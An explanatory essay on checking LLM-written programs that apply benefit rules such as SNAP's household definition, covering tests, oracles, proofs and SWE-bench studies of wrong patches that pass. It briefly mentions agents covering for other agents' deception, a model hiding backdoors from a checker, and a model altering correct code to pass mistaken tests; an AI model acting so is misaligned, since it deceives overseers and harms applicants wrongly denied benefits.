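# Checking code written by language models before it is used to make decisions

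## From a written rule to a deployed program

Governments and companies make many decisions by applying written rules. A benefits office compares a family's income with a limit, and a tax authority works out what a firm owes. Computer programs have done much of this work for decades, and until recently people wrote those programs. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a large share of new software and can turn a rule into a working program in minutes. Someone then has to check the program before an office relies on it, which is hard because a program can run without errors and still apply the wrong rule.

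How much code language models write depends on what is counted. On GitHub, the largest host of source code, more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an AI agent's draft, up from 17% in March. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which others can review before it joins the main copy.) These figures come from GitHub's yearly activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), as cited in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), and they don't measure the quality of the code. The reported shares are higher inside AI companies. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic, its maker, merged as of May 2026, by the company's own count in *When AI builds itself*. Google's chief executive said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its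 New Code* (2026). The same article says the share for the whole industry remains unmeasured. None of these figures is specific to programs that make decisions about people.

### A model that decides, or a model that writes the program

An office can show a language model the rule and each application and ask for a decision. Alternatively, it can ask the model once to write a program that applies the rule, then run that program on every application without the model.

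The main advantage of asking the model each time is that it can read letters and free-text explanations, which a simple program cannot. But this takes a query for every case, and the answer for the same case can vary from run to run. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from venture capital, where investors screen the founders of new companies. Asking the model whether each of 4,500 founders has ever grown a company past 200 employees takes 4,500 queries. A line of code that looks up the company's size takes one query to write and gives the same answer every time.

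Bias is another reason to have a model write a classifier rather than classify each case itself. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) describes agents that write short, readable classifiers from labelled examples. The classifiers then run without a language model. The paper cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on a task of sorting messages. Agents could have sorted the messages directly, but METR had seen agents "present an overly charitable picture" of other agents' reasoning and deception. A written classifier can also be biased, but a reader has some chance of finding the bias in the code.

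*Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, proposes having an opaque model write a readable program and trusting the program instead of the model. It compares this to mathematics, where anyone who can check a proof can trust it without trusting the mathematician, whereas only a good player can judge a chess move. For example, nobody can try every prompt on a medical chatbot to make sure that it never recommends homeopathy, but with a readable set of rules, one might be able to show that no input leads to that recommendation.

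Commenters objected that interesting tasks are full of edge cases, and that large sets of ad hoc rules fail on them. The essay's author replied that the main problem with such systems had been the work of building them, which models could now do, and that some loss of performance was acceptable in exchange for transparency. The author also conceded that the model must not hide backdoors that the checker would miss. The edge-case objection probably applies less to benefits and taxes than to chess, because legislators have already put the rule into words, though words like "reasonable" are hard to code. A more important difficulty here is that checking a benefits program in the same way as the homeopathy program requires first knowing what the benefits rule requires. The homeopathy check works because everyone knows beforehand what the program must never do.

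A program's consistency is attractive, but it also means that one wrong line gets every matching case wrong in the same way until someone notices. A caseworker who misremembers a rule gets only some of one caseload wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme used one bad method, averaging yearly income over fortnights, to calculate welfare debts for hundreds of thousands of people. But once someone finds the wrong line, one correction fixes it for all future cases, and rerunning the program on old applications identifies the people affected.

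### The stages in between

Suppose Section 1 of a heating grant act reads, "A household qualifies if its monthly income does not exceed $2,000." Section 9, many pages later, defines a household as people who live at one address and buy their food together.

Errors can start with the legal text in the prompt. An official may use a version of the act from before an amendment, or paste in section 1 but leave out section 9. If section 9 contains a definition, even a capable model can't recover it.

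The next step is interpretation, which means deciding what the words require in actual cases. This is work for a domain expert who knows the rules, such as a benefits lawyer in this case, or an accountant or clinician in others. Without an expert, the model may interpret "household" in its everyday sense, as everyone at the address.

The interpretation is then written, in ordinary language or formal logic, as a specification of what the program should do. For the grant, it might read, "Add up the monthly incomes of everyone at the address, and pay if the total is $2,000 or less." A specification can be wrong, as this one is, or omit a case, such as an applicant who leaves the income box empty. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) uses 95 decision models already in production, each paired with its legal text. It concludes that language models can save manual effort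 when legal experts specify the interface, but that human verification "remains essential".

Then a person or a model writes the code. Common mistakes at this step include writing `<` instead of `<=` and putting a yearly figure in a monthly field. Tests can miss such mistakes, for example when no test covers a household at exactly $2,000. The tests' expected answers can also come from the mistaken specification, so that code with the same mistake passes and corrected code fails.

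Review comes after that. A reviewer who checks the code against the specification but not the act will approve code that reproduces the specification's errors. Reviewers are also short of time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted coding assistants and agents. With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more of the changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic expects the same problem wherever people cannot review code as fast as models produce it.

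Once deployed, the program runs on the agency's live records. These may list who lives at an address but not who buys food with whom, in which case even a correct program lacks the data to apply section 9. When the legislature raises the limit to $2,200 the next year, the code still uses $2,000 until someone changes it.

In practice, one model may interpret the rule, write the specification, code the program and test it in a single session, leaving no record of how it interpreted the rule. If it misinterprets "household" at the start, the specification, code and tests will all repeat the mistake and therefore agree with each other.

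### Coding errors and misreadings

Suppose Ana earns $1,500 a month and has a lodger who earns $900 and buys his own food. Under section 9, Ana is a household of one and qualifies. The program adds the two incomes, gets $2,400 and refuses her. It also refuses a couple who share their meals and earn exactly $2,000 between them, because the code uses `<` instead of `<=`.

Both refusals are wrong, but for different reasons. The couple lost their grant to a coding error, because the program's author meant to pay households at exactly $2,000 and the code does not. Ana lost hers because the author misread the rule. The program adds her lodger's income, as the author intended, but the rule does not call for that.

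A reviewer cannot distinguish a coding error from a misreading by looking at the program's output alone. If a program ignores an exemption for students, the author may have known of the exemption and forgotten to code it, which is a coding error, or may have thought it did not apply, which is a misreading. The reviewer can ask a human author which it was. It is less clear what a language model "meant", and its later account of its own intentions is weak evidence, so it is more practical to check what the model wrote beforehand, such as its plan, specification or comments. Code that departs from these contains a coding error, while code that matches them but departs from the law reflects a misreading. Ana is still refused if an analyst wrote the mistaken specification and the model coded it faithfully, but the misreading is then the analyst's.

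Some cases fall outside both groups. Lawyers may honestly disagree about whether a couple who cook together on Sundays "buy their food together". A program has to treat the couple one way or the other. Until a court or the agency settles the question, its author is making a policy choice, possibly without noticing.

Engineers have older terms for this distinction: verification is checking whether the program meets its specification, and validation is checking whether the specification is the right one. Comparing `<` with the words "$2,000 or less" is verification, and it reveals the couple's problem. Ana needs someone to do validation, by asking a benefits lawyer whether "everyone at the address" is the correct test.

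### The ordinary checks

Most software goes through some mix of tests, automatic tools and review. A unit test automatically runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For the grant, the input might be one person with an income of $2,000 and the expected result "pay". The source of the expected result is called the oracle, and it could be an expert, a calculator or an official record. If the benefits lawyer worked out that the result should be "pay", the lawyer is the oracle.

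Static analysis means examining code without running it. A type checker reports errors such as an attempt to add a number to a piece of text. A linter flags suspicious or untidy code, such as an unused variable, and a security scanner searches for known dangerous patterns. In the grant program, a type checker would catch an income stored as the word "none".

In a code review, another person, or increasingly another model, reads a proposed change before it joins the main program. The reviewer comments, asks for corrections, and then approves or rejects the change. The problems a reviewer can find depend a good deal on what other material the reviewer has to consult alongside the code.

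A few more terms describe ways of judging tests or going beyond them.

| Term | Meaning | Example for the heating grant |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of a program's lines or branches that a set of tests runs | One test above the limit and one below it run both branches, which gives 100% |
| Mutation testing | Planting small faults in a program to see how many of them its tests detect | Change `<=` to `<`; only a test at exactly $2,000 will fail |
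| Formal proof | A computer-checked demonstration that a program meets a formal specification on every input | The program pays exactly when incomes at the address total $2,000 or less |
| Metamorphic relation | A statement of how outputs for related inputs must compare, usable when the right answer for each is unknown | Raising one person's income must never turn a refusal into a payment |
| Reference implementation | A separately written program for the same rule, which serves as a standard of comparison | The ministry's own calculator, run on the same applications |

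Once someone has corrected the `<`, the program that refuses Ana can pass nearly every check in this table. Its tests can reach full coverage and detect the planted fault, the proof succeeds, and the relation about income holds. Only the ministry's calculator would give a different answer, and only if its builders had taken section 9 into account. Tests and proofs also have limits in principle, however well they are done.

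### What "verifiable" means for generated rules

Mahesh and colleagues, whose paper has the word "verifiable" in its title, used data from VCBench, a set of 4,500 anonymised founder profiles. About 9% of the founders count as successes, meaning their company went public, was bought or raised more than $500 million. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 the layout of the data, eight sample rules and 120 profiles, half of them successes. The model wrote 30 rules, each a short Python expression that returns true or false. One rule returns true if the founder attended a top-50 university and has already taken a company public or sold one.

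An automatic filter then kept a rule only if the founders it matched had a success rate above 9%, by a statistically significant margin, and if it matched between 1% and 50% of all founders. The paper calls this share "coverage", which is unrelated to test coverage. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, combined the remaining rules into a prediction. In a second round, GPT-5.2 received notes on the groups that its first rules had failed to separate and wrote 30 more rules.

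The paper's claim to verifiability rests on three properties: the same profile always gives the same result, each prediction can be traced to particular rules, and a person who finds a result odd can inspect the rule, change it and rerun the program. These properties are useful, and a model that answers case by case does not reliably have them, but the program that refuses Ana would have them too.

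The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Of the founders that the final system picked, 37.5% succeeded, compared with 30.0% for GPT-4o when asked directly, and each found 16.3% of all successes. The system's F0.5 score, which combines these two measures and gives more weight to the first, is slightly lower than GPT-4o's (25.0% against 25.7%), although the abstract describes the system as outperforming GPT-4o. The system's results on the two measures also imply an F0.5 of about 30%, higher than the reported 25.0%; averaging over several splits of the data might explain the difference. More seriously, the researchers ran the filter on all 4,500 founders before splitting the data for testing, so the choice of rules already used the outcomes that the test was meant to predict. The strongest rule of the second round, about cybersecurity experience, matches 0.38% of founders (about 17 people), well below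 the paper's minimum of 1%.

More important for checking legal rules, Mahesh and colleagues had no written rule to misread. Counting a company sold at a loss as a "prior exit" does no harm as long as the rule still predicts success. In a benefits program, treating a defined term that loosely would be a misreading. A benefits office also can't check its decisions by waiting for outcomes, as an investor can. Nothing that happens to Ana next year will show whether she met section 9, so the expected answer has to come from an oracle that already applies the act correctly.

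## What tests, analysis tools and proofs can establish in principle

The heating grant is an invented rule, but the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), a large American benefit formerly called food stamps, defines a household in much the same way. SNAP helps people on low incomes buy food, and state agencies run it under federal rules. Eligibility is decided by household, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* explains, and an ordinary household must pass tests of gross income, net income and assets. Gross income is what the household receives before deductions, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) sets the limit at 130% of the poverty level for a household of that size. A program that gets the household wrong therefore uses both the wrong income and the wrong limit in this test.

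### Two flatmates and one regulation

Suppose Maya and Tom, two unrelated people in their thirties, share a flat but buy and cook their food separately. Maya earns $1,500 a month and Tom earns $3,000. Under the federal regulation 7 CFR 273.1 (eCFR, *Certification of Eligible Households*), a person who lives with others but customarily buys food and prepares meals apart from them is a household of one, so Maya and Tom are two households.

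From October 2026 to September 2027, the gross monthly income limit in the 48 contiguous states is $1,729 for one person, $2,345 for two and $2,960 for three, according to USDA's *SNAP* (2026), a memo to the state agencies. Maya's income is under the limit for one person and Tom's is over it. The standard deduction of $217 reduces Maya's income to $1,283, which is also under the net income limit of $1,330. If she meets the other conditions, she should get at least $25 a month, the minimum benefit for a household of her size.

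A program that counts everyone at the address adds the two incomes, compares the $4,500 total with the limit for two people and refuses both applicants. Tom's refusal happens to be correct. The same misreading can also lead the program to approve people who don't qualify. Someone who earns $2,000, which is over the limit for one person, would pass if they lived with a flatmate who earns $200, because their combined $2,200 is under the limit for two.

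Some states apply a higher gross income limit to certain households. Louisiana's *SNAP Income Eligibility Chart* (2025) lists a limit of 200% of the poverty level for households that qualify through broad-based categorical eligibility. At that level, the limits for 2026–27 would be about $2,660 for one person and $3,608 for two, and the program would still wrongly refuse Maya.

### A program that passes its checks

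The following Python program applies the federal limits under the mistaken reading. Each resident's record has a field, taken from the application form, that shows whether that person buys and prepares food with the applicant.

```python
from typing import NamedTuple

LIMITS = [1729, 2345, 2960, 3575, 4191, 4806, 5421, 6037]

class Person(NamedTuple):
    income: int  # dollars a month, before deductions
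    shares_food: bool  # buys and prepares food with the applicant

def passes_gross_test(residents: list[Person]) -> bool:
    household = residents
    size = len(household)
    limit = LIMITS[min(size, 8) - 1]
    if size > 8:
        limit += 616 * (size - 8)
    return sum(p.income for p in household) <= limit
```

The error is in the line `household = residents`. A type checker accepts it because both names refer to a list of people. A linter on its usual settings finds no unused variables or undefined names. The function never reads `shares_food`, but linters don't normally flag an unread field in a record, since another part of the system may use it.

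Now suppose that the tester also thinks that everyone at an address is one household, and writes these tests:

```python
def test_gross_limit() -> None:
    assert passes_gross_test([Person(1729, True)])
    assert not passes_gross_test([Person(1730, True)])
    assert not passes_gross_test([Person(1500, True), Person(3000, False)])
    assert passes_gross_test([Person(700, True)] * 9)
```

All four tests pass. The test for the nine-person home runs the code inside the `if`, and the tests for smaller homes skip it, so together they cover every line and both branches. The pair at $1,729 and $1,730 would also catch the mistake of writing `<` instead of `<=`.

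For the proof, suppose the specification reads, "For any list of one or more residents, return true exactly when their combined income is at or below the limit for that number of people." Let k be the number of residents. If k is 8 or less, `min(size, 8)` equals k, so the program picks the kth limit in the table and skips the `if`. If k is more than 8, the program adds $616 for each person beyond the eighth to the eight-person limit of $6,037, which is USDA's rule for large households. In both cases the last line compares the combined income with the correct limit for k people, so the program meets its specification on every input.

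Writing the proof reveals a case that the tests missed. The specification has to require at least one resident, because a blank form could give the program an empty list. The program would then look up the income limit at index −1, which in Python means the last item in a list. It would compare an income of zero with the limit for eight people and return true.

But the proof doesn't help Maya. It shows that, in every case, the program gives the answer the specification requires. The program is therefore wrong in exactly the cases where the specification requires a different answer from the law, and only a change to the specification can reduce their number.

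### The test that catches it

This test fails on the program above and so reveals the error:

```python
assert passes_gross_test([Person(1500, True), Person(3000, False)])
```

It is the tester's third test with the word `not` removed. The tester had chosen an input that could expose the misreading but wrote down the wrong expected result for it.

The choice of input still matters. A test with Tom as the applicant would pass whichever way the tester read the rule, because he would be refused under both readings. A useful test needs an applicant for whom the two readings give different answers, and the tester has to know which answer is right.

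Once the test fails, the repair is short:

```python
household = [p for p in residents if p.shares_food]
```

The program now counts only Maya's $1,500 and passes her. Removing the `not` from the third test makes the whole suite pass again with full coverage. Someone could also rewrite the specification and prove that the new version of the program meets it.

The new version is still wrong, because the regulation has exceptions. Spouses who live together count as one household even if they cook separately. So do parents and a child under 22 who lives with them. Suppose Leo is 20, earns $1,000 a month and lives with his parents, who together earn $3,500. Leo buys and cooks his own food. The repaired program treats him as a household of one and passes him. Under the regulation, he belongs to a household of three with an income of $4,500 a month, which is over the limit of $2,960.

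The missing exception can also make the program wrongly deny a family its benefit. If Leo earns nothing and his parents earn $2,500, the repaired program refuses the parents because their income is over the $2,345 limit for two people. The family should qualify because its income is under the limit for three.

The original program got both of these cases right because it counted everyone at the address. An agency that ran the old and new versions on the same applications would see that the answers had changed for Maya and Leo, but the comparison would not show that one change was a correction and the other a new mistake. The tester can't yet write a proper test for Leo, because whoever designed the record for each person left out the exception by not including age or family relationship.

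Adding those fields would fix Leo's case but not others. The eCFR text has separate provisions for boarders, foster children and live-in attendants. It also lets some people aged 60 or over who can't buy and prepare meals because of a disability count as a separate household from the people they live with, if the others' income is at most 165% of the poverty level. For each provision, the coder and the tester could both leave out the same thing.

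### What a run of clean tests shows

An agency could test the program on a random sample of applications instead of a few chosen cases. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for the European Space Agency's suppliers, defines statistical testing as testing in which cases have the same probabilities as in actual use. Its advantage is that it gives an estimate of how often the program will fail.

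Suppose the program fails on a share q of all cases. A random case then passes with probability 1 − q, and n independent cases all pass with probability (1 − q)^n. If every test did pass, the largest failure rate still reasonably compatible with that result is the q for which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the limit is about 1%. If the program failed in 1% of cases, all 300 tests would pass only about one time in twenty.

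*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have done more than 30 operations without seeing a particular complication. After 100 such operations, a surgeon can rule out a risk above about 3%, but not a risk of 2%.

The rule assumes that the test cases have the same distribution as the cases in use, that one test does not affect another, and that there is an adequate way to detect any failure. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, take these assumptions from IEC 61508, an international safety standard, and say that the last one requires a perfect oracle.

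A good oracle, meaning a way to tell whether an output is correct, is fairly easy to find for nuclear protection software. Engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies on the protection system at Sizewell B, a British power station, to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 emergencies. The right response to such an emergency is to shut the reactor down, and anyone can see whether the system did so. An oracle is harder to find for software used in a SNAP office, because the right response to an application is what the office is trying to determine.

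If the oracle can be wrong, the 3/n rule limits something else. Whenever the program's answer differs from the law, either the program differs from the oracle or the oracle differs from the law. It follows that

share of cases where the program is wrong ≤ share where program and oracle differ + share where the oracle is wrong.

Random testing estimates only the middle term. Suppose, for illustration, that the misreading changes the answer for 4% of applicants. A tester who shares the misreading marks 300 random cases, finds no failures and wrongly concludes that the program is wrong at most 1% of the time. A tester with the right reading would almost certainly have found the error with the same 300 cases, because the chance that none involves an affected applicant is 0.96^300, or about five in a million.

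### Groups too rare to appear in the sample

Even with a perfect oracle, a random sample can miss a small group altogether. If people in Leo's position make up 0.5% of cases (again an invented figure), the chance that 200 random tests all miss them is 0.995^200, or about 37%. It takes about 600 tests to bring that chance down to 5%.

This is consistent with the 3/n rule, which gives an upper limit only for the average failure rate. After 200 tests without a failure, that limit is 1.5%, so a program could wrongly decide every case in a group that makes up 0.5% of applications and still be well within it. In a state with a million applications, that would be 5,000 wrong decisions, all about people in the same situation.

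To show with 95% confidence that the program fails for at most 1% of people like Leo, a tester needs about 300 such people. Finding them by random sampling would take about 60,000 cases. The tester could instead select 300 of them deliberately, but would have to know that living with one's parents at 20 makes a difference, and so must already have found the exception in the regulation.

A change in who applies can have a similar effect. Bishop and Povyakalo work through an example with 3,000 clean tests in five classes, where the smallest class received only six tests, or 0.2% of the total. If that class also makes up 0.2% of real cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If it grows to 10.2% of cases, the limit rises to about 4%, even though the program and its test results are the same. Running 300 more tests on that class lowers the limit to about 0.2%. An agency would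 face this problem if, for example, a plant closure brought in many applicants of a kind it had barely tested.

### Misreadings that the coder and tester share

A simple model combines the problems of rare groups and a mistaken tester. Suppose a coder misreads a given clause with probability m, and when this happens, the tester misreads it the same way with probability s. The misreading changes the answer in a share p of cases, and the tester runs n random tests.

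If the tester shares the misreading, no test can reveal it, because the expected answers contain the same mistake. If the tester does not share it, it survives only when all n tests miss the affected cases, which has probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the coder misreads the clause and the mistake gets through testing is therefore

m × [s + (1 − s) × (1 − p)^n].

As n grows, the last part shrinks towards zero and the chance falls towards m × s, but more tests of the same kind cannot bring it below that.

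The table below uses invented numbers. The coder misreads one clause in ten, and each misreading affects 0.5% of cases. One tester shares 60% of the coder's misreadings and another shares 10%.

| Random tests | Misread and undetected, tester shares 60% | Misread and undetected, tester shares 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 200 | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| 600 | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| 2,000 | 6.0% | 1.0% |

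Increasing the number of tests from 600 to 2,000 achieves almost nothing with the tester who shares 60%. Switching to the other tester after 600 tests would do far more. For a rule with 40 such clauses, the first tester would leave an average of 2.4 misread clauses in the program however many tests they ran, and the second would leave 0.4.

The model overstates how well testing works because it assumes that whenever a test fails, someone checks the regulation and corrects whichever is wrong, the code or the test. In practice, the coder may persuade the tester that a correct test is wrong, or a language model told to make all tests pass may change correct code to fit a mistaken test.

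The value of s, the fraction of the coder's misreadings that the tester shares, depends on how the tester works. If one model writes the program and its tests in the same session, s could be close to 1. A tester who starts from the regulation and never sees the code should share fewer misreadings, but s will not fall to zero, because a confusing clause can mislead two careful readers in the same way. Experiments on independently written programs give some idea of how often people make the same mistakes. If two testers each shared 10% of the coder's misreadings and erred independently, together they would let through only 1% of them. The real figure is probably higher, because a clause that misleads one tester is likely to mislead the other.

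### Rice's theorem and the limits of static tools

Static tools and proofs don't depend on a sample, so they avoid the problem of rare groups, but the theory of computation limits them in a different way.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a general limit on what can be learned from a program's text. In modern terms, suppose a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and some programs have the property while others lack it. Then no general method can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

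The usual proof works by contradiction. Suppose a checker could decide, for any program, whether it gives the right SNAP answer on every application. Let D be an unrelated program that may finish or may run for ever. We can build a combined program that, on receiving an application, first runs D and, if D finishes, discards the result and runs a correct SNAP program. The combined program answers every application correctly if D finishes, and never answers if D runs for ever. Checking the combined program would therefore determine whether D finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

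For this reason, automated reasoning about software generally has to approximate (Møller and Schwartzbach, *Static Program Analysis*, 2024). Some tools report every possible error of a certain type, but also raise some false alarms. For example, suppose a line of code stores the word "none" as an income, but only if a long calculation comes out at zero, which it never does. A type checker does not carry out the calculation, so it reports an error that cannot happen. Other tools report only likely errors, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss some real errors. A tool can also return "don't know", or prompt the programmer for help with the proof.

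The approximation brings a benefit that testing cannot offer. Møller and Schwartzbach point out that a static analysis of the right kind can check all possible runs of a program and guarantee something about them. A type checker that reports nothing about the SNAP program has ruled out a certain class of mistakes for every household, including households that no tester thought of. (How often static and proof tools succeed on real code is a matter for measurement.)

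Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it is still possible to prove useful things about particular programs. Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", and the SNAP program is an example, since its proof took one paragraph. Programs that apply benefit rules consist mostly of sums, comparisons and table lookups, and seldom contain loops that might run forever, so they are probably among the easier programs to prove things about.

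The theorem doesn't explain why Maya lost her benefit. Even if the impossible checker existed and could decide any property of any program, an agency would still have to tell it which property to check. If the agency asked whether the program compares everyone's combined income with the limit for that many people, the checker would correctly answer yes.

### The oracle problem

The oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing the correct output for a test. Elaine Weyuker described it in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). She called a program non-testable if there is no way to determine the correct output, or if doing so is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. Her examples include programs written to find an unknown answer and programs that produce more output than anyone can check.

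Weyuker also discussed testers who misunderstand what the program should do. Such a tester believes that they have an oracle, but compares the output with a specification that differs from the original one. This is the situation in Maya's case. It is arguably worse than having no oracle, because a tester without one at least knows that the answers are unchecked.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) formally defines a test oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a program's behaviour in a test, though it may have no answer for some tests. The paper compares this with the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that is always right and that people can know only in the most trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right.

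The mistaken SNAP tests are unsound because they accept a program that wrongly refuses Maya, and incomplete because they would reject one that passed her.

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the expected answer comes from. The largest group, with 317 publications, uses a formal specification, which for the SNAP program contains the misreading. Another 245 derive the oracle from other sources, such as an earlier version of the program, its documentation or a relation between the outputs for different inputs. An earlier version would help Maya if its programmers had read the regulation correctly, and the documentation might help on the same condition.

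A further 76 publications rely on what Barr and colleagues call implicit oracles, which check for behaviour that is wrong in nearly any program, such as a crash. Testers need no specification or knowledge of the subject to use them, so they can apply them almost anywhere and test a program on millions of random inputs. For the same reason, these oracles can't detect a misread rule, since a program that wrongly refuses Maya still runs normally.

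The remaining 56 deal with cases where no automatic oracle is available and a person has to judge the output. Judging takes time, so much of this research looks for ways to give people fewer or clearer cases. Barr and colleagues note that people find arbitrary machine-made inputs harder to judge than recognisable ones. This probably matters a good deal for rules like SNAP's. A benefits lawyer who sees a list of two incomes and the word "refuse" may well accept it, whereas a description of two flatmates who cook separately would remind most benefits lawyers of the household rule.

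In some cases even the lawyer can't give a single right answer. The regulation uses the word "customarily" without specifying how many shared meals a week count as customary. Where the regulation's household rules don't clearly address a situation, a state agency may apply its own policy if it does so fairly and consistently throughout the state. The expected answer may therefore have to come from the state's policy manual, and could differ between states.

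Maya's case has a clear answer. The difficulty in testing cases like hers is getting the expected answers, not finding the inputs. For homes with two people and whole-dollar incomes up to $5,000 a month, there are about 25 million pairs of incomes, or 50 million cases once the flatmate's `shares_food` can be true or false. An ordinary computer could run the program on all of them in minutes, but nobody could work out 50 million expected answers by hand, and a second program that supplied them would also need checking. Yet a single case is enough to expose the mistake if its expected answer comes from someone who has read the household definition.

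## Benchmark experiments on unit tests

To find out how often wrong code passes its tests, researchers run more thorough tests on code that has already passed. Most use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks for comparing language models.

### HumanEval with eighty times the tests

HumanEval, one of the most widely used benchmarks of the early 2020s, has 164 small tasks in Python. The model writes each function from a short description, and a few tests grade it. One task asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's function sorted the elements and then turned them into a Python set, which doesn't keep its elements in order. It still passed because the elements in the few test lists happened to come out in the right order.

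*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool for finding such mistakes. For each task, ChatGPT suggested about 30 difficult inputs, and the tool generated up to 1,000 more by making small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.1. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its solutions that passed the original tests was wrong. ChatGPT's score fell from 73.2% to 63.4%.

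EvalPlus got the expected answer for each new input by running a reference solution written by a person. But Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One, meant to recognise valid dates, combined `and` with `or` without the necessary brackets and so rejected the 31st of every month. None of HumanEval's own tests revealed this. If that solution had supplied the expected answers, a correct date checker would have failed a test on 31 December, and a program with the same mistake would have passed. The researchers therefore rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before using them.

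### Patches that passed and were wrong

Later experiments mostly use SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023 built on bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). SWE-bench then runs tests that the model hasn't seen, which the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Some of these tests fail until the bug is fixed, and others check whether the patch has broken anything else. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after professional developers screened out unfair ones.

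One SWE-bench task is to make the plotting library seaborn fit a curve to data with missing values. The developers' test uses data with values missing from both x and y. An agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the two lists then had different lengths. It passed the test but would fail on data with a value missing only from x. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found this case by using GPT-4o to write more tests and looking for patches that behaved differently from the human fix. They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in one version of SWE-bench. Of 584 patches that had passed on those 26 tasks, 92 were wrong. Across two versions, they counted 345 wrong patches that had passed, some only because the benchmark's software had parsed the test logs incorrectly.

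SWE-bench also leaves many existing tests unused, because it runs only the test files that the developers changed as part of their fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's full set of tests on the passing patches from three coding tools, and 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a model search for inputs on which a patch and the human fix gave different results, and it found such inputs for 29.6% of the passing patches. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. They estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by about six percentage points.

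Two studies from 2026 found higher shares. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The tests rejected 2,184 of the patches. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The UTBoost tests rejected only 105 of the same patches, so the number of wrong patches a study finds depends a lot on how hard it looks. In Ma, Mikek and colleagues' *SWE-Proof* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 passed the tests on 425 of the 500 tasks. Other models then tried to write, for each patch, a test that it would fail and the human fix would pass. They succeeded for 134 patches, or 32% of those that had passed. (The paper gives 26.8%, which is the share of all 500 tasks.)

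| Study | Passing patches examined | Result | Basis for the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, UTBoost | 584, all on 26 tasks with weak tests | 16% wrong | New tests, with manual review of differences from the human fix |
| Wang and colleagues | Those of three coding tools | 11% wrong (estimate) | All developer tests, plus manual review of a sample |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-ABS | 11,041 from 30 agents | 20% rejected | New tests, corrected by hand where they were too strict |
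| Ma and colleagues | 425 from one model | 32% rejected | Any difference from the human fix that a new test reveals |

Each study used different patches and a different standard, so the rising figures don't mean that models are getting worse. Ma and colleagues' standard is the strictest, because it can reject an acceptable patch for differing from the human fix. If only 28.6% of their 134 rejected patches were certainly wrong, as in Wang and colleagues' sample, the share would drop from 32% to 9%. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different models and different methods for finding differences. Even 9% is far too high for a program that decides who gets a benefit.

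SWE-ABS examined 100 of the patches that its tests had rejected and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others. Only seven were boundary or off-by-one errors, such as writing `<` instead of `<=`. An incomplete fix resembles the SNAP program that didn't account for Leo, the 20-year-old who lives with his parents. The categories describe the errors but not their causes, so they don't show how often a model misunderstood the bug report and how often it understood the report but coded the fix badly.

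### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

METR (2026) checked AI-written patches with human reviewers instead of more tests. Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 of these patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to allow for inconsistent reviewing.

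Even with this allowance, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests.

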